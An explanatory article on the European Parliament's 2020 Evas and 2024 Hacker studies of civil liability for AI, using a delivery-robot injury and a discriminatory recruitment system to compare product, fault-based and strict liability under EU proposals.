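# The European Parliament's 2020 and 2024 assessments of civil liability for AI

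## Civil liability for AI and how the European Parliament assesses new law

Civil liability law determines who must compensate a person who has suffered harm. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department, has published two major studies on how that law should treat harm from artificial intelligence. Evas (2020), in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, estimated what common EU rules would be worth compared with separate national ones. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, criticised the analysis behind a law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had since proposed, and recommended a wider law on software in general. Both studies went to Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI). They still matter because the question is only partly settled. The Commission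 withdrew its proposal in October 2025, which leaves many victims dependent on national rules that were not written with AI in mind.

### Three routes to compensation

A victim in the EU may have up to three kinds of claim, and can pursue more than one at a time. After a road accident, for example, an injured cyclist might sue the driver for carelessness, the car's owner under a rule that makes owners pay whether or not they were careless, and the manufacturer if the brakes were defective. None of these claims requires a contract between the two sides. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) set the three routes side by side. With product liability updated to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the comparison looks like this:

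| | Fault-based liability | National strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Anyone at fault: producer, service provider, user, owner, hacker | Owner or operator of certain technologies, such as cars, aircraft and nuclear plants | Manufacturer of the product or of a component; in some cases importers, distributors and online platforms |
| Possible claimants | Anyone, including companies | Anyone, including companies | Individuals only |
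| Damage | Whatever national law protects, which can include lost profit, discrimination and distress | Varies; typically death, injury and damage to property | Death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), loss of private property or private data |
| What the victim must prove | Damage, fault, and a causal link between them | That the risk materialised, for example that a car was involved in the accident | Damage, a defect, and a causal link between them |

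Fault means intent or negligence, and negligence means falling short of the care that the law expects. The victim normally has to prove all three elements, though a few member states presume fault once the victim has proved the other two. Strict liability does not require fault. The usual justification is that a person who benefits from exposing the public to a risk should pay when the risk causes harm. Its scope differs considerably between countries, and some national rules cover dangerous activities in general. Product liability falls between fault-based and strict liability. The manufacturer's conduct is irrelevant, but the victim must show that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

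### A delivery robot and a recruitment system

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. Or suppose an employer screens job applications with an AI system, which rejects a man because of data that closely track his ethnicity, before anyone has read his application. In 2022 the European Commission named mobile robots and recruitment systems among the AI products that companies were already starting to deploy.

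The pedestrian can bring a product liability claim against the robot's manufacturer. She can also bring a fault claim against the manufacturer or the delivery company, for instance because the company failed to install an update or supervise its fleet. A strict liability claim is less certain. In *AI liability in Europe*, the Vienna law professor Wendehorst (2022) observed that most EU countries already make the owner of any motor vehicle strictly liable, so victims are no worse off when a car drives itself. She thought that lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones might be among the few accident-prone machines not covered by existing strict liability rules. Delivery robots may well be another example, depending on how a country defines a vehicle.

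If a human courier had collided with the pedestrian, the courier's negligence would usually be easy to show, and the employer might be liable for it under the rules on vicarious liability, which is liability for the conduct of others. But according to Wendehorst, many courts refuse to extend those rules to machines. The delivery company is then liable only for its own mistakes, so the pedestrian has to identify one.

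The rejected applicant is worse off. He cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which excludes pure discrimination and pure violations of privacy, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024). Strict liability regimes mostly concern physical dangers. That leaves a fault claim, where Wendehorst saw an "accountability gap". Her example was a bank whose credit-scoring system wrongly turns a customer down. If the bank bought the system from a recognised supplier and deployed it properly, it has committed no fault and can "hide behind the AI", although it might have been liable for the same mistake by a clerk. The same reasoning applies to an employer. EU anti-discrimination directives from 2000 reduce this problem in hiring cases by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest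 discrimination. But an applicant who knows only that he did not get an interview may have no such facts.

### Why AI makes proof difficult

The Commission based its case for new rules on a few features that some AI systems share. These systems are autonomous, so an action that no human scripted comes between anything a person did and the damage. They are opaque, so even specialists may be unable to explain that action. They are also complex, often with components from several companies, so the victim may not know whom to sue.

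The European Commission analysed an example similar to the delivery robot. A street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, and slightly injures the baby. The vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. Perhaps the supplier never issued an update that would have fixed this, or the cleaning company never installed it. The remote supervisor may have been inattentive, or an attacker may have jammed the sensors. An expert with access to the logs could probably rule out jamming, and could show that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected obstacles. The expert might still be unable to explain why it was missing, or to show that this made the robot drive on, since AI also runs the route planning and the low-level controls. If the court requires the victim to exclude every other explanation,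 all the fault claims may fail.

This account is plausible, but in 2022 the Commission acknowledged that the problem had not yet arisen in any court case, because most of the systems in question had not reached the market. It relied instead on commissioned studies and a public consultation, in which 74% of 227 respondents agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case when the AI was opaque and complex. Among businesses, the likely defendants, 41% agreed and 28% disagreed.

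Wendehorst doubted that judges would be so demanding. She asked whether a court wouldn't simply infer that something was wrong with a robot that suddenly knocked someone over, without an analysis of its code. The Commission's treatment of the stroller case partly supports her view, since it concluded that showing a defect in the robot "should not be difficult" after a crash into a stationary object. Proof therefore seems hardest in fault claims, where the victim must show a particular human error and not just a bad outcome. It is also harder for the job applicant than for the pedestrian, because a collision is visible evidence that something failed, whereas a rejection looks the same whether or not the system worked properly.

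### The AI Act and the two liability directives

Three EU laws bear on these cases, although one of them never got past the proposal stage.

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, aims to prevent harm. Apart from its bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes recruitment software. The European Student Think Tank's *Closing the gap* (2025) lists several of these duties: providers must keep records of events over the system's life, write instructions that make human oversight possible, and report serious incidents to the authorities. A victim would often need those records, but the European Commission pointed out that its draft of the Act gave victims no right to see them. Wendehorst pointed out that the draft also gave victims no right to damages, and the final Act does not provide one either.

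The revised Product Liability Directive replaces a directive of 1985 and settles an old doubt by defining software as a product. It applies to all products, with or without AI. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. The European Union also wrote into it several provisions that make proof easier:

- Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
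- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after sale from software updates, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as those updates are within their control.

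The new rules improve the pedestrian's position against the manufacturer. If the robot veered into her for no apparent reason, she can invoke the presumption for obvious malfunctions, which the manufacturer would then have to rebut. The rules do not help her against the delivery company unless it built the robot or substantially modified it. They also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. If the robot reached the market before then, her claim falls under the 1985 directive, which does not cover property damage below €500 and leaves manufacturers free to argue that software is not a product.

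The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, dealt with the fault-based claims that product liability leaves out. It would have covered any defendant, any victim and any type of damage that national law recognises. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running file on the proposal, describes two main tools. The first would have let national courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. The second was a rebuttable presumption of causality. If the defendant had broken a duty designed to prevent that type of damage, the court could presume that the breach had led to the harmful result unless the defendant showed otherwise.

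If the pedestrian could prove that the delivery company had ignored a compulsory safety update, under the proposal she would not also have had to prove that the update would have prevented the collision. The job applicant could have requested the recruitment system's records and checked them for a breach of the AI Act's rules on data quality. However, the think tank cep noted that the directive would not have applied where an AI system merely supplied information for someone's decision, so it would not have covered him if a recruiter had looked at the system's score and then rejected him. The Commission answered that such cases are ordinary ones because the victim can challenge a human decision.

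Neither tool removed the need for fault. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022), the European Commission said it had chosen rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool". It had rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would have made defendants disprove their fault from the outset, because the extra liability risk might hamper innovation and slow the uptake of AI.

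### How Parliament asks for a law

In most areas of EU law, only the Commission can formally propose legislation, but Parliament can ask it to do so under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A committee first drafts a legislative-initiative report, which the full Parliament then adopts by an absolute majority of its members. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the report on AI liability, published in May 2020 as the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), and attached a detailed text for the law he wanted. Parliament adopted its resolution that October.

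According to *The European Parliament as legislator*, a scholarly account of the procedure, the Commission must reply within three months but does not have to agree. If it agrees, it must present a proposal within a year or include one in its next annual work programme. If it declines, it must give Parliament detailed reasons. In *Parliament's right of initiative*, the European Parliament's 2022 summary of its position, members complained that the Commission had not followed up most of the legislative-initiative reports adopted since 2011.

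The 2020 study belongs to this first stage. It is a European added value assessment, which a companion study from the same month, *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), defined as an assessment of the net benefit of EU action compared with action by individual member states. The comparison matters legally because the EU is supposed to act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves. It also gives Parliament some leverage, because the Commission must respond to the analysis of added value if it refuses a request. But a study of this kind accompanies a request that is already under way. Voss's draft was four months old when the liability assessment appeared, so the assessment could strengthen or weaken the argument for a law but did not originate the idea.

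A complementary impact assessment comes later, after the Commission has proposed a law. The Commission publishes its own impact assessment alongside a major proposal, and a parliamentary committee that finds gaps in it can ask EPRS for further work. JURI did this for the AI Liability Directive. It set specific research questions, and EPRS commissioned Philipp Hacker, an outside author, to answer them.

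Neither kind of study states the Parliament's position. EPRS includes a disclaimer in its studies that the content is the sole responsibility of the authors and that their opinions should not be taken as an official position of the Parliament, which only a vote can establish. The two are easily confused. For example, the headline of Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* (2024) attributed Hacker's recommendations to the "European Parliament".

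## The 2020 assessment and Parliament's call for strict liability

Parliament had asked for liability rules for robots and AI in February 2017, but the Commission had not proposed any when Voss wrote his draft. Tatjana Evas's 232-page assessment, written to accompany the draft, came out on 25 September 2020. Evas says in the introduction that the study aims to explain why liability should be central to AI policy, establish how existing EU and national law would apply to AI, and estimate what common rules would be worth. The chapters follow that order, with policy options just before the estimate. Civile.it's *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale* (2020) reprinted the introduction.

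### From divergent national laws to an EU law

Evas began with the purposes of liability, drawing on existing literature. Liability compensates people who are harmed, and it gives a company that expects to pay for accidents a financial reason to prevent them. It may also affect how fast a technology spreads, because investors want to know what a product could cost them and customers want to know that someone will pay if it hurts them.

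The next chapter dealt with the limits of the Product Liability Directive, which in 2020 was still the 1985 version. Martens and Garrez (2019) had pointed out in an earlier study for EPRS, *Cost of non-Europe in robotics and artificial intelligence*, that the directive excluded services and that it was unclear whether it covered software. Claims outside the directive fell under national law.

Evas therefore collected the rules of 19 member states and mapped how each combines fault-based and strict liability. A summary of the findings, *EPRS’s New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, quotes the conclusion of "great divergence", both in the current rules and in how easily they could adjust to AI. Hardly any country had written rules specifically for AI, apart from some on drones, autonomous vehicles and medical applications. Evas expected national practice to diverge further without common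 action, possibly enough to obstruct the single market. Early EU action would avoid this and reduce costs for AI producers.

The argument relies on the rule that, in cross-border accidents, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. A company that sells the same robot across the EU may therefore be strictly liable in one country and liable only for negligence in another. It has to take legal advice and buy insurance that cover each country's rules, and a small company might decide to sell in fewer countries instead.

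The evidence for this is uneven. Evas's data show that national liability laws differ, but the claim that they would differ in how they treated AI was a forecast, since there was almost no AI-specific law to compare. National liability laws have also differed for as long as the single market has existed, and companies still sell cars and machinery across it. The case for EU action therefore requires some reason why the differences matter more for AI. The European Commission's 2022 proposal argued that courts faced with an opaque system might adapt existing rules to reach a fair result, so businesses would struggle to predict the outcome even in one country, and more so in several. That is a reasonable argument for common rules, but not for strict liability in particular.

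### Where the €54.8 billion and €498.3 billion came from

Evas estimated that EU action on liability could add €54.8 billion to the EU economy by 2030 through more research and development in AI. The estimate rose to €498.3 billion when it included broader effects such as fewer accidents, health and environmental benefits, tax revenue and benefits to users.

Evas built these estimates on the data, methods and results of two earlier EPRS studies: a 2018 study of liability and insurance for connected and autonomous vehicles, and the 2019 study by Martens and Garrez, lawyers at DLA Piper, with the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics. Evas described the new figures as preliminary because the two studies covered only certain sectors and mainly one type of impact.

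The 2019 study shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. It used a macroeconomic model called E3ME to compare the EU economy in 2030 with and without harmonised rules on liability and insurance for AI and robotics. It covered transport and logistics, household products, entertainment and medicine, but left out self-driving vehicles. The central assumption was that harmonisation would speed everything up by one year, so that research planned for 2031 would happen by 2030. For the companies producing the technology, this meant 10% more spending on research and development. Martens and Garrez acknowledged that the literature contained no solid evidence for assumptions about research or investment. The model then worked out what would follow if the assumptions were true:

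| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Employment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| More research and development only | +0.04% | +0.01% |
| Faster adoption of AI as well, without extra investment | −0.11% | −0.37% |
| Faster adoption of AI as well, with extra investment | +0.03% | −0.23% |

The study's abstract gives only the 0.04% figure, which assumes that harmonisation leads to more research but not to faster adoption of AI. When the model included faster adoption, AI directly replaced about 720,000 workers, more than half of them in health and residential care. GDP then rose or fell depending on whether companies also invested an extra €100,000 for each job replaced. The study called the overall effect "highly uncertain".

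The model also offered little basis for choosing between types of liability. It assumed a new framework that could build on the Product Liability Directive and would therefore target producers. It counted stricter rules only as a cost, because producers in countries with weaker consumer protection would buy 10% or 20% more insurance cover. It put no value on preventing accidents or compensating victims, which are the main purposes of liability law.

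The €54.8 billion and the 0.04% do not measure the same thing. EU output was roughly €14 trillion in 2019, so 0.04% of it is about €5.6 billion, a tenth of Evas's figure. Evas may have added up gains over about ten years, or the 2020 estimate may cover more, since it also draws on the study of autonomous vehicles. The phrase "by 2030" fits either a yearly or a cumulative total. As a yearly gain, €54.8 billion would be about 0.4% of GDP, so it is safer not to quote the figure that way.

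The €498.3 billion figure warrants even more caution, because about nine-tenths of it comes from the broader effects, which occur only if better liability rules lead people to adopt useful AI sooner or operate it more carefully. Evas's list of broader effects in the introduction does not include the job losses that turned one of the 2019 results negative.

The results are sensitive to scope, as a later estimate shows. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) calculated that a lack of EU action on AI in road transport alone could cost between €231 billion and €275 billion in 2030, and that action could create between 5 and 6 million jobs. That estimate covered measures to increase users' trust as well as liability rules, so it does not isolate the effect of liability. However, less than two years earlier, a study for the same service had predicted that harmonised rules in other sectors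 would reduce employment. Evas's caveats are also sometimes left out when the larger number is cited. Arguing for a new liability law, the think tank CEPS (2025) wrote that AI liability rules could add "up to" €498.3 billion, and gave fewer accidents as its example of a broader impact.

In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* (June 2023), ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that promotes free trade, took the opposite view of a related reform, the Commission's revision of the Product Liability Directive. Its econometric analysis found that legal uncertainty significantly affects value added in the EU, and ECIPE argued that technology-intensive sectors are especially sensitive because they need so much investment. It accused the Commission of underestimating the new legal risks in the revision. The Commission itself roughly estimated that the revision would raise companies' liability insurance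 premiums by 25% on average.

The paper concerns product liability, so it does not directly contradict an estimate about AI liability in general. Both sides assume that legal uncertainty deters investment, but they disagree about whether a new EU law reduces uncertainty by bringing national regimes closer together or increases it by giving courts unfamiliar concepts to interpret. A new law could easily do both, increasing uncertainty in the first years and reducing it later.

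### What Parliament asked for

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted its resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament asked for a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, and attached a full draft.

Under that text, the operator of a high-risk AI system would be strictly liable for death, injury and property damage, and for "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss. The operator could not defend itself by arguing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. It would escape liability only if the cause was force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, or if the victim was solely to blame. If the victim was partly to blame, the operator would pay less. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm, and operators would have to carry enough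 insurance to cover it. The European Parliament compared the operator to the owner of a car, who controls a risk to the public and must insure against it.

For all other AI systems, liability would still depend on fault, but the court would presume the operator was at fault. To escape liability, the operator would normally have to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update.

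Parliament used "high risk" to mean autonomous systems with a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people could reasonably expect. It contrasted a system that endangers strangers in a public square with one that a surgeon uses on a patient who has agreed to it. The AI Act later gave the term a different meaning.

These rules would favor the pedestrian with the broken wrist. If delivery robots counted as high-risk, she would only have to show that the robot caused her injury. The delivery company, or in practice its insurer, would have to cover her medical costs and lost earnings, even if no one could explain why the robot hit her. If delivery robots did not count as high-risk, the company would have to prove that it had made no mistake, and it could lose the case if it had missed an update. It would have to pay even if a hacker had caused the collision and could not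 be found.

The rejected job applicant would gain much less. Recruitment software does not fit Parliament's idea of high risk very well, so he would probably have to rely on the presumption of fault. He would also have to show a verifiable economic loss, which might mean proving that he would have got the job.

### Does the operator really control the risk?

The main scholarly objection to this scheme is that it may hold the wrong party liable. Parliament justified making operators liable on the ground that they control the risk, but the more autonomous a system is, the less control its operator has. A delivery company cannot redesign its robots' vision software, but the manufacturer can. If liability is supposed to encourage safety, it should fall on whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply. Martens and Garrez expected strict liability for owners or users to lead producers to take more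 risks, although they considered this a benefit to innovation.

Defenders of operator liability can reply that the company still decides how many robots to run, on which streets and under how much supervision. These decisions affect the number of accidents however good the software is. The operator is also the easiest party for a victim to find. Bertolini (2020), in another study for JURI, wanted strict liability to fall on the party best able to manage a risk, so that victims would have a "single entry point for litigation". That party need not be the system's user. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

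Parliament partly anticipated the objection. Its definition of operator included "backend" operators, which continuously define a system's features and supply data and essential support, unless product liability already covered them. An operator that had compensated a victim could also try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But to do so under the Product Liability Directive, it would have to prove a defect, so the delivery company would face the problem of opacity instead of the pedestrian. That is an improvement, since the company has the robot's logs and a contract with the manufacturer. But where a defect is hard to prove even with the logs, the manufacturer will have less incentive to make its robots safer.

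### How much did the study influence the resolution?

Evas's study can hardly have shaped the basic design, because Voss's draft of 4 May 2020 already combined strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for other systems, compulsory insurance and ceilings on compensation. In June, LexBlog's *Outlook on a common liability framework for high risk AI systems* (2020) reported that JURI expected to debate amendments by early July and vote on 28 September. The study appeared three days before the planned vote.

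It could still have influenced the final changes, some of which were substantial:

| | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Adopted text, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The "deployer"; backend operators count as producers | Frontend operators, and backend operators not covered by product liability |
| Harm | Death, injury and property damage | Also significant immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss |
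| Ceiling for death or injury | €10 million per incident, shared among all victims | €2 million, apparently per victim |
| Ceiling for property damage | €2 million per incident, shared among all victims | €1 million, apparently per victim; also applies to immaterial harm |
| High-risk systems | Drones, highly automated vehicles, traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and cleaning devices for public places | List left blank |
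| Other systems | Presumed fault | Presumed fault, but strict liability after repeated serious incidents |

The blank list affected the pedestrian most. The European Parliament's draft had named "autonomous robots" used for assistance, which might well have included delivery robots, but the adopted text left the Commission to decide whether delivery robots were covered.

The new ceilings are hard to interpret. According to the preamble, they apply to each victim separately, so an accident that seriously injures ten people could cost the operator up to €20 million. But Parliament kept Voss's clause that reduces each payment when the victims' combined compensation exceeds the maximum. If that clause prevails, the ten victims would share €2 million, a fifth of the maximum Voss had proposed.

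None of these changes can be clearly traced to Evas. The distinction between frontend and backend operators came from a Commission expert group, which Voss had cited in May. The group's November 2019 report had also recommended strict liability for some operators. The adopted resolution lists Evas's study among its references but repeats none of the figures. It also calls for a careful impact assessment before any further legislative steps, so members evidently still considered the economic question open. Voss and his colleagues may have seen earlier versions of the study or spoken to Evas, but the published texts show only that the study supported a design Parliament already had.

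### The Commission's answer in 2022

The Commission took almost two years to respond with a proposal. Like Parliament, it concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) that existing liability rules, especially national rules based on fault, were not suited to claims over AI. It also shared Parliament's aim, which Madiega (2023), in the EPRS briefing *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, described as giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Voss's draft contains almost the same wording, but so does the Commission's own White Paper of February 2020, so the similarity is not evidence of Parliament's influence.

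In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared three options:

- make it easier for victims to prove their claims;
- do the same, and also harmonise strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, with compulsory insurance;
- begin by easing proof, and later review whether strict liability and insurance are needed.

Parliament's request was closest to the second option, but the Commission chose the third because it wanted to see how the technology, legislation and case law developed before going further. Parliament had given some support for waiting by acknowledging in its resolution that highly autonomous, high-risk systems were still very rare.

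The choice affected what victims would have to prove. Under Parliament's text, the delivery company would have been strictly liable or would have had to prove that it had been careful. Under the Commission's text, the pedestrian would normally have had to prove a breach of duty before she could rely on the presumption of causality. The Commission also proposed a directive instead of a regulation, and left it to national law whether victims could claim for immaterial harm.

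The European Commission explained in an annex to the impact assessment how it had taken the resolution into account. The proposal reflected Parliament's request most clearly in its review clause, which would have required the Commission to consider strict liability for the operators of certain AI systems, together with compulsory insurance. The preamble credited this idea to Parliament. The review was due five years after the deadline for writing the directive into national law.

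## The 2024 assessment and its proposal for a software liability regulation

The Commission's proposal made little progress for two years. Lawmakers set it aside while they negotiated the AI Act. By 2024 they had also agreed on the revised Product Liability Directive, and several governments and members of Parliament doubted that a second liability law was still necessary. JURI's complementary impact assessment appeared on 19 September 2024. In it, Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, concluded that the law was necessary but that the Commission had analysed it poorly and drafted it too narrowly.

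### Gaps in the Commission's impact assessment

The Commission had compared rules easing the burden of proof with strict liability, but Hacker found that it had explored too few options. *Tackling AI liability*, a summary of the assessment by the law firm Linklaters, lists the main omissions: a regulation instead of a directive, strict liability combined with caps on compensation, and either wider presumptions of negligence or a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof. Parliament's 2020 resolution had included versions of all of these, so the Commission had never properly tested the law that Parliament asked for. Hacker also called the Commission's cost-benefit analysis "abridged", especially for strict liability.

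The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments before a proposal goes ahead, had raised similar concerns after examining a draft in April 2022. Its opinion, the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was "positive with reservations" and noted "significant shortcomings". The Board asked why the draft did not discuss Parliament's request for a complete reversal of the burden of proof. It also saw no real difference between easing the burden of proof now and doing so with a planned review, since the Commission can review any law later.

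The figures in the draft help explain the Board's doubts. The Commission expected its preferred option to add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. It assumed a 5% gain in the part of the market that suffered from legal uncertainty, which implies an affected market of €10 billion to €22 billion. But the 5% came from a study of a different policy, which combined easier proof with harmonised strict liability for a few applications. That study had estimated gains of 5% to 7% in the affected cross-border trade for six uses of AI, including delivery robots. The Commission took the bottom of the range because its option left out strict liability. The estimate therefore cannot show whether strict liability would have been worth adding, which was the main choice the Commission faced.

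The draft estimated the extra insurance premiums at €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year, but gave no figure for the additional compensation that victims would receive.

The Board told the Commission to revise the draft, and the published proposal gave reasons for rejecting a full reversal. Hacker assessed this final version and still found options and calculations missing. The Board had also asked why the law should cover only AI, when national liability rules differ just as much for other products and services. That question could support either dropping the law or widening it, and Hacker wanted to widen it.

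### What Hacker recommended on strict liability

Summaries of the assessment differ on whether it recommended strict liability. Agence Europe's headline said the directive should include it, but the article says only that the Commission should take account of the 2020 resolution. *AI Liability Directive* (2024), by the law firm Noerr, reports that lawmakers "should consider" strict liability for certain systems. The most specific account, *The EU considers changing the EU AI Liability Directive into a software liability regulation*, published on Inside Privacy by the law firm Covington, says Hacker set out arguments for and against strict liability and recommended a more detailed assessment of whether future versions should include it. Parliament's abstract is consistent with this account, since it says the study "discusses" a mixture of fault-based and strict liability.

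He saw benefits in simpler compensation, better enforcement, and making companies bear the costs they cause. He also saw risks of deterring innovation, especially by small companies, of encouraging vexatious lawsuits, and of keeping useful AI off the market. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, a legal commentary, criticized him for not proposing a way to balance the benefits and risks.

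Breaking the AI Act's bans on certain AI systems leads to administrative fines, which do not compensate anyone. For these systems, according to MediaLaws, Hacker recommended either strict liability or irrebuttable presumptions of fault and of the link between that fault and the system's output. Under either, the defendant could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. The presumptions would fit more easily into a fault-based directive.

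Hacker had gone further in his academic work. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022, revised 2023), he argued for strict liability for some high-risk systems, depending on whether they have to harm some people even when they work properly. A self-driving car or a diagnostic system should not harm anyone if it works properly. Hacker wanted the professional operators and developers of these "illegitimate-harm" models to be strictly liable, up to a cap that would keep the risk insurable. A recruitment or credit-scoring system has to disadvantage some people even when it works perfectly. If a hundred people apply for one job, ninety-nine will be rejected, and strict liability could make the employer compensate all of them. For these "legitimate-harm" models, Hacker wanted courts to presume fault and causation and let the operator rebut both.

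He suggested a rough numerical test. A system causes legitimate harm if a considerable share of its outputs, for example more than 20%, would cause damage even with perfect predictions. (The paper attaches this test to the other label, evidently by mistake.)

The distinction would avoid applying strict liability where it makes least sense, but some systems fit both categories. Medical AI is one of Hacker's examples of illegitimate harm, yet a system that ranks patients for scarce intensive-care beds must put someone last. Classifying particular uses rather than whole fields would probably work better.

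Bertolini opposed any cap on damages. He argued that a €2 million ceiling could be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car accident with several victims.

### Harm that product liability leaves out

The main argument against the AI Liability Directive was that the revised Product Liability Directive had made it unnecessary. Hacker replied that product liability does not cover much of the harm that AI is likely to cause. LexBlog lists the gaps he identified:

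- discrimination, as in the case of the rejected job applicant;
- violations of personality rights and other fundamental rights, for example a fabricated video that damages someone's reputation;
- damage to property used for work, such as a courier's van hit by a delivery robot;
- pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury or damaged property, such as the cost of being wrongly refused a loan;
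- environmental harm, including the energy and water that large AI models consume.

Hacker's argument is strong for the first four items. He had pointed out in his earlier paper that AI in employment, lending and insurance mostly causes financial loss, so a law limited to injury, property and data misses several uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. His argument is weaker for the environmental item, because a fault claim needs an identifiable victim whose damage the defendant caused, and it is hard to see who could prove that one company's electricity use had harmed them.

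However, as MediaLaws noted, the directive would have left national law to decide which of these losses a victim could recover.

### High-impact systems

The Commission had taken its risk categories from the AI Act. Hacker thought this was a mistake because the Act classifies systems by their risk to society, and a system can endanger individuals without posing such a risk. He proposed a wider category of "high-impact" systems, covering all high-risk systems as well as general-purpose AI, insurance uses beyond life and health, and autonomous vehicles, rail and marine equipment, and other transport systems that the Act leaves mainly to older sectoral laws. Victims could then use the stronger rules on disclosure and causation for all of these systems.

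General-purpose AI is the most debatable addition, and Hacker had apparently changed his mind about it. In an earlier paper, he described a model used in 1,000 applications, only one of them high-risk. He argued that strict liability should apply to that one use and the ordinary rules to the other 999, because otherwise the cost could be prohibitive for developers. The 2024 category covers general-purpose systems whatever their use. High-impact status would bring disclosure and presumptions rather than strict liability, so the change is smaller than it looks. But a developer could still face disclosure orders over a harmless-looking use that Hacker's earlier plan would have treated more leniently.

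### Easier proof and easier disclosure

The Commission's presumption of causality linked a breach of duty to the output of an AI system, but a failure of human oversight usually comes after the output. If a recruiter approves a discriminatory ranking without reading it, the recruiter's carelessness did not produce the ranking, so the presumption may not apply. Hacker recommended that courts also presume causation when a provider does not provide for adequate human oversight, or when the company using the system does not exercise it.

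He proposed a similar presumption for general-purpose AI. If a provider broke its safety duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, the court would presume that the breach had led to the harmful output. These duties include evaluating the model, documenting serious incidents and reducing "systemic risks". They apply only to models that the Act considers to pose such risks, broadly the most capable ones, so the presumption would too.

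MediaLaws objected that nobody could tell which measures were enough to reduce systemic risks until the EU had a code of practice, and that providers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The final code appeared in July 2025 and partly answers the first objection. The second is a reason to let providers rebut the presumption, and Hacker accepted that they should be able to. According to Linklaters, he would have allowed this where they had later corrected the original breach. But they could not rebut it simply by arguing that all machine-learning models make mistakes. He had explained in his paper that this defence would be available in every case and would make the presumption worthless.

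Hacker also wanted to give victims earlier access to evidence. The Commission would have required them to support the plausibility of their claim with facts and evidence before a court ordered disclosure. Under his proposal, they would only have to show that they had suffered harm and that an AI system was involved, and perhaps that a connection between the two was not implausible. The defendant would have to present the evidence in a form that consumers or their lawyers could understand. Competitors would still have to meet the higher standard, so that they could not use lawsuits to obtain trade secrets.

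The exception for competitors is sensible but may be easy to get around. MediaLaws pointed out that a claimant could become a competitor later, and called for limits on reusing or passing on the information.

Bertolini had a more basic objection, that the Commission's presumptions offered victims little compared with what victims had to prove to use them. He expected courts to fall back on more familiar national rules. Hacker's changes would reduce this problem, particularly at the disclosure stage, but in most cases the victim would still have to prove a breach of duty. Under the strict liability that Bertolini preferred, most of the disclosure rules and presumptions would be unnecessary.

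### Dividing the bill between companies

Several companies may contribute to the same accident. Hacker recommended joint liability along the supply chain, with EU rules on how the companies then divide the compensation among themselves. He offered several policy options, including a presumption that each liable company bears an equal share.

Suppose the delivery robot injures the pedestrian so badly that her damage comes to €90,000, and that the supplier of the vision software, the robot's manufacturer and the delivery company are all liable. With joint liability she can claim the full amount from the delivery company, which then seeks contributions from the other two. The final bill depends on the rules for those contributions:

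| Situation | Software supplier | Manufacturer | Delivery company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery company recovers nothing | €0 | €0 | €90,000 |
| Equal shares | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Equal shares, but a contract bars claims against the manufacturer | €30,000 | €0 | €60,000 |
| Supplier shown to be two-thirds responsible, with the rest split equally | €60,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |

The last row assumes that companies could rebut the presumption. Another of Hacker's options would void contract terms like the one in the third row, so the manufacturer would still have to pay its €30,000. He also suggested exemptions for small companies. If the software supplier were exempt from contributing, the other two might pay €45,000 each. If the supplier were also exempt from the pedestrian's claim, and her claims against the others were reduced by the supplier's share, she could lose €30,000.

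Equal shares are a convenient starting point because the pedestrian gets her money without waiting for the companies to agree on who was to blame. But they reflect responsibility poorly. A fourth liable company would reduce every share to €22,500, including that of the company best placed to prevent the accident. The rule would therefore do little to improve safety unless companies regularly challenged the equal split.

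### What the job applicant would gain

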